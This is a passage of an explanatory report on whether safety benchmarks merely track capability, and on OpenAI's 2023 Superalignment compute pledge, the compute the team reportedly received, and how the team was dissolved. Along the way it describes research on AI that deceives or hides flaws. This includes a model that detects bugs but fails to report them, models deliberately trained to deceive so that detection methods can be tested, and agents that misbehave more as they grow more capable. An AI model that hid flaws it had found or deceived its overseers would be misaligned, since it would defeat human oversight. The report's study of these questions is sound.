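A high correlation across models doesn't prove that a safety method is useless. The InstructGPT team started from GPT-3 and changed only the later training. At every size but the smallest, its models beat GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, so the improvement didn't come from a larger model. Comparing methods on the same starting model separates a safety team's contribution from general progress. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that researchers often abandon such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular.

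### Later studies of safety benchmarks

*Safetywashing* covered chat models from 2024 and earlier, and several later papers have examined how well its findings hold up. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) looks at benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. In one of these benchmarks, R-Judge, a model decides whether records of an agent's behavior are safe. Across 20 models, scores on a standard knowledge test had a correlation of 0.71 with average accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 with accuracy on safe records alone. Whether a benchmark appears to measure capability can therefore depend on which score a lab reports.

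The paper also shows how small samples can mislead. The correlation of 0.16 was 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models. In another comparison, an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks disappeared when they increased the sample from seven models to 18. *Safetywashing* used 26 chat models, which is a larger but still modest sample. By a standard approximation, a measured correlation of 40 percent among 26 independent models is compatible with a true value between about zero and almost 70 percent. A measured correlation of 80 percent implies a true value of roughly 60 percent or more. The finding that ETHICS or QuALITY mostly tracks capability therefore looks fairly secure, but the exact proportion of benchmarks above or below the cutoff is less certain.

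Safety benchmarks also give inconsistent results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank models. Benchmarks of the same capability ranked models in a similar order, but those meant to measure the same safety property, such as bias or the refusal of harmful requests, often did not, and some pairs had correlations near or below zero. The paper doesn't treat this as proof that the tests are bad, since a property like bias may have many separate parts. But it makes safety progress harder to judge than capability progress for a manager dividing up chips. A capability team that improves on one test will probably improve on similar ones, while a safety team may do well on one test and poorly on another.

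*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. This agrees with the negative correlations in *Safetywashing*. Work on these problems can still have commercial value, because customers who let an agent use their files and accounts have good reason to want one that attackers can't hijack. Some safety work that once had little product value may now have a lot.

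### Whether labs should reward mixed-purpose work

Funding what works is normal management, and a safety team has no special right to keep computing time it uses badly. Safety methods also protect people only if developers use them. If two methods prevent harm equally well, but one slows a model down and the other improves it, competing companies are more likely to adopt the second. OpenAI's paying customers used InstructGPT, and their use showed the researchers which parts of the method worked outside a laboratory. Ouyang and colleagues considered that feedback essential for improving alignment techniques.

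The main objection is that if a method helps sell a product, the company has a reason to pay for it from the product budget anyway, so chips set aside for safety might achieve more elsewhere. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a companion post to *Safetywashing*, recommends leaving properties that improve with general capability to capability researchers. It argues that such problems will shrink as models get better, and that safety teams may have only a small compute budget when AI systems begin to automate AI research, so they should spend it on problems that greater capability won't solve.

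This advice is roughly the reverse of what the loop rewards, and it is hard to follow because researchers have to predict which problems will persist. The post notes that truthfulness was less closely linked to capability in less capable models than it is now, and it expects the same change for sycophancy. A team that avoided every property correlated with capability might abandon one just before a little more work made it reliable, or pick one that later models would have fixed without any help.

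Mixed-purpose work can also leave out the hardest cases. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that improving current models doesn't directly address problems that would arise only with AI more capable than people. RLHF relies on people telling good answers from bad ones, which becomes harder when they can't check the work. A lab could keep funding methods that make today's models more pleasant and reliable and still be unprepared for these more capable systems. It could also make them arrive sooner, if the commenter is even partly right about ChatGPT's effect on investment.

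Much of this disagreement depends on whether methods that work on current models will also work on much more capable ones. If they do, the loop directs compute to useful safety research, although it gives researchers too little reason to look for bad news. Otherwise, it takes compute away from work that would be needed later.

In practice, a cut from 10 percent of the lab's compute to 2.1 percent would mostly harm neglected work that needs large experiments, and could stop it altogether. But even small experiments may depend on models that took far more compute to train. The 60 petaflop/s-days that produced InstructGPT were useful only because OpenAI had already used 3,640 to train GPT-3 and let its alignment team work with the model.

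## The July 2023 pledge: what OpenAI promised

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a new research group, the Superalignment team, and promised to dedicate a fifth of the compute it had secured to the team's problem. The team's goal was to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and cofounder, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they wrote that superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade and could lead to human extinction, and that OpenAI had no way to control it.

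In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike said that other teams took over aligning OpenAI's current models after ChatGPT became a success, and that probably more than a hundred people were doing that work by then. The Superalignment team had about 20 people and worked on problems that OpenAI expected to have later.

### The automated alignment researcher

Leike expected RLHF, which depends on human judgment, to fail for systems much smarter than people, and he wanted AI to do most of the research on a replacement. The idea goes back at least to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which proposed building a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can. The 2023 plan had roughly these steps:

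1. Other researchers build a model capable enough to do machine learning research. Leike told Wiblin, who interviewed him for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours that summer, that such models would come anyway and that building them was not his team's job.
2. The Superalignment team trains such a model to do alignment research honestly. Since people can't find every flaw in its work, a second AI model points out possible flaws for them to confirm. This is an example of scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people evaluate AI. The team also studies how to train a model on easy problems that people can check so that it behaves well on hard ones that they can't.
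3. The team tests the model with methods it did not use in training, such as automated searches for bad behavior and for suspicious patterns inside the model.
4. To find out whether those tests work, the team deliberately trains some models to deceive people, giving them harmless goals such as getting someone to say a certain phrase.
5. If the researchers come to trust the model, they hand most of their work over to it. It helps to align a somewhat smarter successor, which helps to align the next one, and so on up to superintelligence.

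Step 2 fails if the assistant detects flaws but doesn't report them. Leike described a measure of this called the discriminator-critique gap. Researchers train one copy of a model to distinguish correct programs from programs with planted bugs, and they ask another copy to describe any bugs it finds. Suppose the first copy recognizes 90 percent of the flawed programs, but the second describes the bug in only 60 percent. The gap of 30 percentage points suggests that the model can detect many flaws it doesn't report.

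Leike gave Filan a rough timetable. The team would have a good idea of which techniques could work by mid-2025 and would have mostly finished the automated researcher by mid-2026. It would spend the last year using the automated researcher to work on superintelligence. The project could take longer if AI progress slowed, because GPT-4 was not smart enough to be much use for alignment research. A commenter in *Introducing Superalignment*, a discussion of the announcement on the forum LessWrong, had heard from an OpenAI insider that the four-year goal was only to build the automated researcher. But Leike, whose public statements are better evidence, confirmed to Filan that the goal included aligning systems far smarter than people.

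### Why the plan needed so much compute

Leike summed up the strategy as an attempt to "turn compute into alignment". He told Wiblin that computing power had played a major part in all the big advances of the previous ten years, and that he expected this to be partly true of alignment too. With more chips, the team could run more capable assistants to look for flaws. It could also extend earlier OpenAI work in which GPT-4 wrote an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model. Doing the same for the largest models would take far more computing power.

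The greatest demand would come once an automated researcher existed. Leike wanted it to take over 99 or even 99.9 percent of the team's tasks. If people's time is the only limit on how much research gets done, then

research output = 1 ÷ (1 − share of tasks automated)

where 1 is the output without automation. Automating 90 percent of the tasks multiplies output by 10, 99 percent by 100 and 99.9 percent by 1,000. The formula assumes that the AI's part of the work takes no time at all, which is only roughly true if the lab has enough chips to run very many copies. Leike thought the team would probably never have more than a hundred human members in its four years, and he expected it to grow through "millions of virtual people" instead.

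The plan therefore needed very different amounts of compute at different times. Leike told Wiblin that, as of mid-2023, none of the team's methods was ready to run at scale. A budget that kept most of the chips for the final year could have suited the plan, provided the team had enough compute before then to find methods worth scaling up.

When Filan asked why OpenAI had chosen 20 percent rather than 5 or 80, Leike answered that the figure had to be large enough to show that the company was serious. A much larger figure would have made people doubt that OpenAI could keep the promise and still train leading models. OpenAI did not base the figure on an estimate of what the work would require, and Leike said "we don't really know" how much compute the team would need.

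### Two versions of the promise

OpenAI stated the pledge twice in the announcement, in different words. In the opening lines, it introduced the team and its two leaders, then promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Because this follows the team's introduction, "this effort" seems to mean the team's own work.

Further down, OpenAI promises the same 20 percent again, this time spread over four years and meant for the problem of aligning superintelligence. It calls the team its "chief basic research bet" and says it expects many teams to contribute, from those that develop new methods to those that scale them up and deploy them.

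The difference matters for judging whether OpenAI kept its word. The first version required it to give the chips to the Superalignment team, while the second let it count chips used by any team, as long as the work was on aligning superintelligence. Leike favored the broader reading within weeks of the announcement. When Wiblin suggested that the new team might have more compute per person than almost anyone, Leike replied that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team", and that another team that was good at scaling things up might use much of it. As a leader of the team, he had good reason to claim the compute for it, so his answer is strong evidence that OpenAI had the broader reading in mind from the start.

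Even on the broader reading, computing time for OpenAI's existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer would not naturally count, because the announcement describes the team's work as an addition to those efforts. But the boundary is blurry. Leike wanted to judge his team partly by whether its methods helped to align GPT-5, and experiments to test this would serve both a future product and the long-term problem.

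Leike defined the computing power "secured to date" as everything OpenAI could use at the time plus everything it had ordered. This left out anything OpenAI might buy later.

Many accounts of the pledge left out this condition, which turned a fixed amount of compute into a share that would grow with the company. The South China Morning Post ran a Reuters story, *ChatGPT maker’s mission to prevent AI from ‘going rogue’* (2023), under a headline saying the project would use up a fifth of OpenAI's compute power. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wrote in its newsletter that the team had 20 percent of OpenAI's compute. Shapira, in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, likewise described the pledge as 20 percent of the company's compute resources for the team.

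### What OpenAI left undefined

Anyone who wanted to check the pledge would have needed at least four details that the announcement doesn't give:

- The unit. OpenAI could have counted chips, chip-hours, dollars or electrical power, and these give different answers as chips improve. For example, a fifth of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2023 was equal to 2.1 percent of its capacity two years later if measured in gigawatts, but only about 1.2 percent in Epoch AI's estimates of computing power.
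- The yearly schedule. OpenAI could have spread the compute evenly over the four years or held most of it back until the end.
- The recipient. The two versions of the promise leave open how much had to go to the Superalignment team.
- Who would check. OpenAI named no auditor and promised no reports on the compute it used. It also didn't give the total it had secured, so nobody outside could work out what a fifth of it was.

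The missing schedule also caused confusion inside the company. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work who said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It might have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Kahn's sources all said the team never received anything close to 20 percent.

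Leike told Filan that if the team missed its four-year goal, it would have to tell the public. He also thought that anyone auditing an AI system should be independent of the lab that built it, because people easily convince themselves of what they have an incentive to believe. But he was talking about research results and the safety of models, and the pledge included no similar check on how OpenAI used its chips.

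### A fixed amount and growing use

The following illustration uses invented numbers to show why "to date" matters. Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 provides 100 units a year for four years, or 400 in all. The pledge is then worth 80 units, or 20 a year if OpenAI spreads it evenly. Suppose also that the company's total use starts at 100 units and triples every year as it buys more chips. The pledge's share of use in year *n* is

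share = 20% ÷ 3<sup>(*n* − 1)</sup>

| Year | Total use | Fixed pledge | Pledge as a share of use | 20 percent of that year's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20 |
| 2 | 300 | 20 | 6.7% | 60 |
| 3 | 900 | 20 | 2.2% | 180 |
| 4 | 2,700 | 20 | 0.7% | 540 |
| All four | 4,000 | 80 | 2.0% | 800 |

OpenAI could keep this promise by spending only 2 percent of its compute over the four years on the problem. A promise of 20 percent of each year's compute would have required ten times as much compute, with more than two thirds of it due in the last year.

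Tripling is a realistic assumption. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief financial officer (Friar, 2026), put the company's capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Computing power grew faster than electrical power because newer chips do more work per watt. If total use grew fourfold a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimates, the pledge would come to 0.9 percent of use over the whole period and 0.3 percent of use in the last year.

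The illustration probably understates the pledge in one respect. The compute OpenAI had already secured included chips on order, so it may have been due to grow after the first year. If it provided 100 units in the first year and 300 in each of the other three, the pledge would be worth 200 units, or 5 percent of the 4,000.

The schedules that Kahn's source described also make a large difference. If 5 percent a year means 5 of the original 100 units, the pledge comes to only 20 units over four years, or 0.5 percent of total use. If OpenAI back-loaded those 20 units, researchers could get 2 units a year for three years and 14 in the fourth. A promise of 20 percent of each year's use would require 40 times as much compute in total.

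At the time, a skeptical listener asked, through Wiblin, whether OpenAI might be increasing its investment in capabilities much more than in alignment. Leike thought the pledge should instead be compared with earlier spending on alignment, and said the increase was much more than threefold. Filan asked whether OpenAI would keep the proportion at 20 percent as it acquired more chips, and Leike said it depended on how things went. He was confident that a team with a good plan for using more compute could get it.

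Leike's comparison makes sense for research that needs the same amount of compute each year, but his team wanted to study the most capable models, which were likely to need more every year. A fixed amount would then cover fewer and fewer of the most important experiments. His confidence about getting more also depended on future decisions by OpenAI's leaders, which a pledge is meant to settle in advance.

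### Reactions in 2023

"20% of compute is not a small amount," Leike wrote on Twitter, in a post quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). He called the pledge the largest investment in alignment ever made, and thought it probably exceeded everything humanity had spent on alignment research until then. That is plausible, since the field was small, but he gave no figures for either amount.

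Many people who worried about AI were impressed. One commenter on LessWrong wrote that this was "the most hopeful I've been in a long time" and wanted Google DeepMind and Anthropic to outdo OpenAI. The Center for AI Safety described the pledge as the largest commitment to AI safety research by any leading lab or government, but warned that 20 percent might not be enough. It noted that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had suggested that labs spend about half their resources on safety.

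Mowshowitz (2023), in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, praised the pledge but doubted that the plan would work. He noted that OpenAI had promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured so far, not 20 percent of its future compute, but he still considered this far more than anyone had expected. His main objection was that an AI able to do alignment research as well as a person could also do capability research, so OpenAI would have to build a dangerous system before it knew how to align one. He also expected errors to build up as each model aligned the next. The safety advocate Connor Leahy raised a similar concern about the first step, telling Reuters that a human-level AI could cause havoc before anyone got it to solve safety problems.

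OpenAI had already acknowledged some of these risks. In its 2022 description of the approach, it conceded that the least capable models that could help with alignment might already be too dangerous if they were not themselves aligned. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes a March 2022 post in which Leike called it plausible that a system very similar to an automated alignment researcher would speed up AI progress more than it would speed up alignment.

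By 2023, Leike had an answer to this. He told Filan that far fewer people worked on alignment than on capabilities, so alignment would gain more if automation helped both groups equally. But automated researchers need chips to run on, and a lab that gave 2 percent of its chips to alignment and most of the rest to capabilities would not be helping both equally. Leike's argument is much stronger if alignment has a large share of the lab's compute when automation arrives, and a fixed amount of compute could not guarantee that share.

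Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his pessimism about alignment, asked Leike how the team would notice that it was failing or moving too slowly. Leike replied that the team would measure progress on each part of its research plan, see how well aligning GPT-5 went, and watch how fast the technology developed. He didn't mention tracking how much of the promised compute the team had received.

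## What compute the Superalignment team received, and how the team ended

Almost everything known about the compute the Superalignment team received comes from people who worked on the team or close to it, and most of them spoke anonymously. They had reason to be careful. Kahn reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's exit agreement allowed the company to take back the equity of former employees who criticized it. Altman said that OpenAI had never done so and that he hadn't known about the clause. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the team's first members, could speak more freely than most. He told Patel in 2024 that he had given up close to $1 million in equity because he didn't want to sign such an agreement.

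The idea for the team came out of several meetings in spring 2023, according to an April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. Altman stopped talking about endowing a prize and argued for an in-house team instead. Farrow and Marantz wrote that the 20 percent of compute OpenAI then promised was potentially worth more than $1 billion. Leike described the initiative to them as "a pretty effective retention tool", and Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had recruited many people with the compute commitment.

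### Quarterly budgets and flex requests

The team got its chips through OpenAI's normal quarterly budgets. Between budget rounds, researchers could also request extra chip access, which OpenAI called "flex compute". They usually did this to start a new project.

According to the half-dozen anonymous sources who spoke to Kahn, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice president of research, told the team when the company had turned down a flex request. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and other executives took part in the decisions, the sources said. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, and his article does not identify who set the quarterly budgets.

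The same sources all said that the team never came close to 20 percent and that executives routinely rejected its flex requests. One person on the team told TechCrunch much the same, and said the refusals had blocked the team from doing its work. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a running log of the events, quotes the TechCrunch report.

Rejected flex requests can hurt a team even if its quarterly budget covers the chip-hours it needs. Suppose a team has 100 chips, which provide 216,000 chip-hours a quarter, and wants to run an experiment that needs 300 chips for two weeks. The experiment would use about 101,000 chip-hours, less than half of the budget, but the team never has 300 chips at once. Without flex compute, if the experiment can run on 100 chips, the team can spend six weeks on it and stop everything else. Otherwise it has to wait for the next quarterly round and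 hope for a bigger budget. The Superalignment team lasted only about ten months, so it went through three or four of those rounds.

### The estimate of 1 to 2 percent

Kahn's sources didn't say how much compute the team got. The first published figure came almost two years later, in The New Yorker. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told Farrow and Marantz that its resources were between 1 and 2 percent of "the company's compute". One researcher on the team said that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with the worst chips.

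The New Yorker's percentage has a different base from the pledge, which covered only compute secured by July 2023. The four people apparently compared the team's compute with everything the company had at the time. At the fourfold annual growth that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, that total would have been about 3.2 times as large in May 2024 as in July 2023, so 2 percent of the May 2024 total would equal roughly 6 percent of what OpenAI was using in July 2023. The team's share of the secured compute would be smaller still, because that compute also included chips on order. Even after this generous conversion, The New Yorker's figure is consistent with what Kahn's sources said.

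The age of the chips could matter as much as their number. If the team had 2 percent of OpenAI's chips and these ran at a third of the speed of the rest, it had only about 0.7 percent of the company's computing power. It is unclear from the quoted passage whether the four people were counting chips or had already adjusted for speed. If they had adjusted, their figure shouldn't be reduced further.

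Even a small percentage of OpenAI's compute was worth a lot of money for a team of about 25 people. If the promised 20 percent was worth $1 billion, 1 to 2 percent of the same total was worth $50 million to $100 million. Most academic groups could not have afforded that much, and they had no access to GPT-4's internals. The team still had less compute than OpenAI had promised and less than the team's plan required.

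Researchers on the team believed that OpenAI was reserving its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this, according to Farrow and Marantz, but the passage includes no denial of the 1 to 2 percent figure. They also write that Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If that is accurate, a senior executive acknowledged the shortfall while the team still existed, though the passage doesn't identify who described the conversation.

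The two articles cite about ten anonymous people, but some may be counted twice, since both groups came from the same small circle. They were close to the team and would have known when it lacked chips. But researchers see their own quotas and refused requests more clearly than the company's total compute, so their claim that the team got far less than 20 percent is more reliable than the specific estimate of 1 to 2 percent. Some later summaries left out such qualifications. Tech Brew, for instance, repeated the estimate without mentioning the four people behind it, and said that all of the team's compute was on the oldest hardware, although the researcher had said only that most of it was.

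Aschenbrenner, speaking under his own name, told Patel that OpenAI had decided not to keep the compute commitment. In his view, people could reasonably disagree about how much compute the team should have had, but OpenAI had made the promise publicly because it knew something more urgent than long-term safety research would always come up. He gave no figure and referred to existing press reports, so his account supports the main claim but adds little detail.

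### The November 2023 board crisis

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted to fire him and told him the news. CNN (2024) reported that when staff rebelled, Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the firing and signed an employee letter calling on the whole board to resign. Aschenbrenner refused to sign and said Leike was one of the two most senior people who hadn't signed. Altman returned as chief executive within days, and Sutskever left the board.

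Sutskever remained an employee but stopped coming to work, and Time reported that people made memes asking where he was. Some reports said he was still leading the team remotely, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to the team's work after Thanksgiving and played no part in directing it. Leike was now the team's only active leader. Five of the sources said that getting compute became harder after the crisis, though another said it had been a problem from the start.

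### The weak-to-strong experiments

The team's first paper came out a few weeks later. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a talk given days before publication, Burns (2023) introduced it as a new research direction for alignment. The paper addressed the problem that had led Leike to look for a successor to RLHF: people would have to train a superhuman model with feedback that is often wrong.

No such model existed, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in the paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the people with a small AI model and the superhuman model with a larger one. They used versions of GPT-4 that had only learned to predict text. The largest had taken about 10 million times as much compute to train as the smallest. For each task, the experiment had three steps:

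1. The researchers trained a small model, the teacher, on correct answers. They then had it answer new questions, on which it made some mistakes.
2. They trained a large model, the student, on the teacher's answers, mistakes included.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision.

They scored the student by how much of the gap between the teacher and the perfectly supervised copy it had closed:

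gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (perfectly supervised accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

For example, if the teacher gets 60 percent of the questions right, the student 75 percent and the perfectly supervised copy 90 percent, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points, or half of the gap. A student that only copied its teacher would recover none of the gap.

Students nearly always did better than their teachers, but how much better depended on the task.

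| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | Effect of improved methods |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, on topics such as ethics and common sense | More than 20% even with very weak teachers; often above 50% for the largest students | From about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest teachers; sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were similar in size | Clear gains from training through models of intermediate size |
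| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Some gain, but most of the gap remained |

The large improvement on language questions came from changing the training objective to reward the student for being confident in its own answer, even when the teacher disagreed. This seems to work because a large model has already learned a lot about the subject from its original training, so the teacher mainly needs to show it which task to do. Without this reward, students with much weaker teachers often improved at first and then got worse as they learned to copy the teachers' errors. The reward reduced this copying. Larger students were also less likely than smaller ones to repeat their teachers' mistakes, which surprised the researchers.

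The chess experiment tested a central part of the team's plan, which was for each model to help align a slightly smarter successor. The researchers used a small model to train a somewhat larger one, used that to train the next, and so on up to the largest. In chess, this worked better than using the small model to train the largest one directly. In early tests, it helped only a little with the language questions and not at all with predicting people's preferences.

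Of the three tasks, preference prediction is the most relevant to how OpenAI aligned its products, because RLHF depends on a reward model that predicts human preferences. It also had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further advances, and they called their methods proofs of concept that they would not recommend using yet.

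The researchers also described two ways in which their experiment might be easier than the real problem. The large models had been trained on a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks, so their training data already contained the right answers, which may not be true for superhuman abilities. A future model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it could imitate human errors more easily than the large models imitated the small models' errors. Kahn's summary of the paper, that a weaker model successfully controlled a stronger one, overstates the result, because the weaker model only supplied answers for training and had no power over what the stronger one did afterward.

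### How much compute the paper needed

Like the InstructGPT team, the researchers adapted models that OpenAI had already built. Training a model on a token (a short piece of text) takes about the same amount of arithmetic whether it happens during the original training or later, so the cost of one experiment can be estimated as

cost of one run = cost of original training × (tokens in the experiment ÷ tokens in original training)

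If the original training used 10 trillion tokens and 22 million H100 chip-hours, an experiment using 10 million tokens would need a millionth of that compute, or about 22 chip-hours, which would cost $44 at $2 an hour. A hundred chips could do almost 10,000 such runs in a quarter. These numbers are assumptions, and failed attempts, larger datasets and less efficient use of the chips would add to the cost. But most of the runs would have cost less, because they used smaller models. The researchers kept the full GPT-4 out of the experiments until they had settled on their methods, mainly so that it could serve as a fair final test.

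On these assumptions, a team with a small fraction of 1 percent of OpenAI's compute could have produced the paper. Its publication is therefore weak evidence either way about whether the team had enough chips. Burns and colleagues listed low cost as one of the design's advantages, since other researchers could study the same question without an expensive model. They needed OpenAI mainly for access to GPT-4 and its smaller relatives.

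OpenAI also announced Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million program for outside researchers working on the alignment of superhuman AI. That money would rent about 570 H100s for a year at $2 per GPU-hour. The sum is generous for academics but only about 1 percent of the value The New Yorker put on the compute pledge.

### What the team could not do

One of Kahn's anonymous sources said that the lack of compute had stymied the team's more ambitious ideas. Neither that source nor the person who spoke to TechCrunch named a project that OpenAI had refused to support, so any list of lost experiments would be guesswork.

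Leike's 2023 plans included work that a shortage of compute may have held back, such as explaining the neurons of the largest models or deliberately training large models to deceive people. The shortage is less likely to have affected the automated alignment researcher itself, because Leike didn't expect to have a suitable model until later.

If the team's methods were not yet ready to run at scale by spring 2024, the compute shortage would mainly have slowed the search for methods worth testing at scale. This loss is hard to measure because nobody knows which of the experiments the team could not run would have worked.

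### The resignations of May 2024

The team had begun losing people before its leaders left. William Saunders resigned in February 2024 for reasons that were unclear at the time, according to Gizmodo's *William Saunders*. That spring, OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, reportedly for leaking. He told Patel that the supposed leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comments. He said the company also held against him a memo he had sent to the board about weak security. He had also pressed OpenAI's leaders to keep their public commitments. His dispute with the company calls for some caution about his account of the compute pledge, but his main claim agrees with the other sources.

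On May 14, Sutskever announced that he was leaving. Fortune (2024) reported the next morning that Leike had posted "I resigned" almost immediately afterward.

Sutskever did not blame a lack of compute. In his farewell, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most tasks) that was safe and beneficial (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). In October 2025, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, according to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. But he also confirmed that he had written memos accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, so his polite farewell did not fully describe his views.

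Leike gave his reasons in a series of posts on X on Friday, May 17. He said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities and had reached a breaking point. He wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including on security, monitoring and alignment. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months. "Sometimes we were struggling for compute," he added, and the research was getting harder. He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

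Leike's posts are the best public evidence that the team was short of compute, because he ran the team and wrote under his own name. He was more restrained than the anonymous sources, writing that the team struggled "sometimes", giving no figures and not mentioning the 20 percent pledge. He also presented compute as one part of a wider disagreement about what OpenAI should work on. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*, relaying a Bloomberg report, described Sutskever's exit as the final straw for Leike after his difficulty getting resources.

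Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" on safety and was committed to doing it. In a joint post, he and Brockman called for rigorous testing and for "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would put more effort into testing the models it was developing and less into theoretical work on controlling much more powerful future models.

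### How OpenAI dissolved the team

OpenAI confirmed the same Friday that the Superalignment team would no longer exist as a separate unit. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024), the company said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research to help achieve its safety goals. John Schulman, another cofounder, became the scientific lead for alignment.

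Accounts of the timing differ. Kahn wrote that after Leike left, the company told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. OpenAI told CNN that it had begun dissolving the team "in recent weeks". Both could be true if managers started moving people before they told the whole group. In that case, the resignations were not the only cause of the breakup, and Leike may have known that he was about to lose his team.

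The reassignment also made the pledge harder to check. OpenAI's four-year timeline for the project ran until July 2027, but no single team now had a compute budget to compare with the promised 20 percent. Researchers who continued the work would get their compute from other groups' budgets, which also covered other projects.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that some former members of the Superalignment team had moved to teams where they could pursue similar projects. Others left OpenAI. By late August, Schulman had gone, and so had seven of the 12 people who wrote the weak-to-strong paper, including Burns, Leike and Sutskever. Kokotajlo estimated that about 16 of OpenAI's roughly 30 researchers on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained. His count included people who had never been on the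 Superalignment team, so it doesn't show how many of the team's 25 members stayed.

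## Was the pledge broken? OpenAI's reading and the rival explanations

Two months after OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team, five US senators asked the company whether it still planned to keep its promise to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research. This was the first of 12 questions in their letter to Altman of July 22, 2024 (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). They asked what steps OpenAI was taking to keep the promise or, if it didn't plan to, what the actual percentage was. They cited the 2023 announcement and Kahn's article.

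Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied nine days later (NDTV, 2024). He wrote that the company had promised the previous July to devote "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured" to AI safety over several years. He added that OpenAI had always meant this compute to go to safety work in all its teams, "not just to a specific team", and that it was still upholding the commitment. Because his answer was yes, he didn't have to give the percentage. The senators had also asked what steps OpenAI was taking, but his answer about compute described none.

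Altman repeated the claim the next day in a post quoted by LatestLY (2024), writing that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of "the computing resources" to safety efforts "across the entire company". He didn't mention that the pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023, a limit that Kwon's "had secured" at least implied. The senators' question and NDTV's summary of Kwon's letter omitted it too. Anyone who read only these versions would have thought OpenAI had promised a fifth of all its compute, which by 2024 was a much larger amount.

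### How the reply compares with the announcement

The promise changed in several ways between July 2023 and August 2024:

| | Announcement, July 2023 | Kwon's letter, July 2024 | Altman's post, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 20 percent | At least 20 percent | At least 20 percent |
| Of what | Compute secured to date | Compute OpenAI "had secured" | "The computing resources" |
| Purpose | Aligning superintelligence | AI safety | Safety efforts |
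| Who does the work | Mainly the Superalignment team, with help from many others | Teams across the company | Teams across the company |
| Period | The next four years | Several years | Not given |

Kwon's claim about who could use the compute was well supported. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that it expected "many teams to contribute", and Leike told Wiblin much the same within weeks.

In 2023, OpenAI dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It said the new team's work would be in addition to existing work on the safety of current models, misuse, disinformation and bias. In a footnote, Leike and Sutskever explained that they chose the word "superintelligence" over "artificial general intelligence" to stress a much higher level of capability. Safety work such as training ChatGPT to refuse a request for malware therefore falls outside the stated purpose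 of the compute.

If only work on superintelligence counts toward the pledge, other teams are unlikely to have made up the difference between the promised 20 percent and the 1 to 2 percent that Superalignment reportedly received. Leike said in July 2023 that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined Superalignment, according to AIwire, so probably few people elsewhere in the company were working on superintelligence. OpenAI named no other team doing this work.

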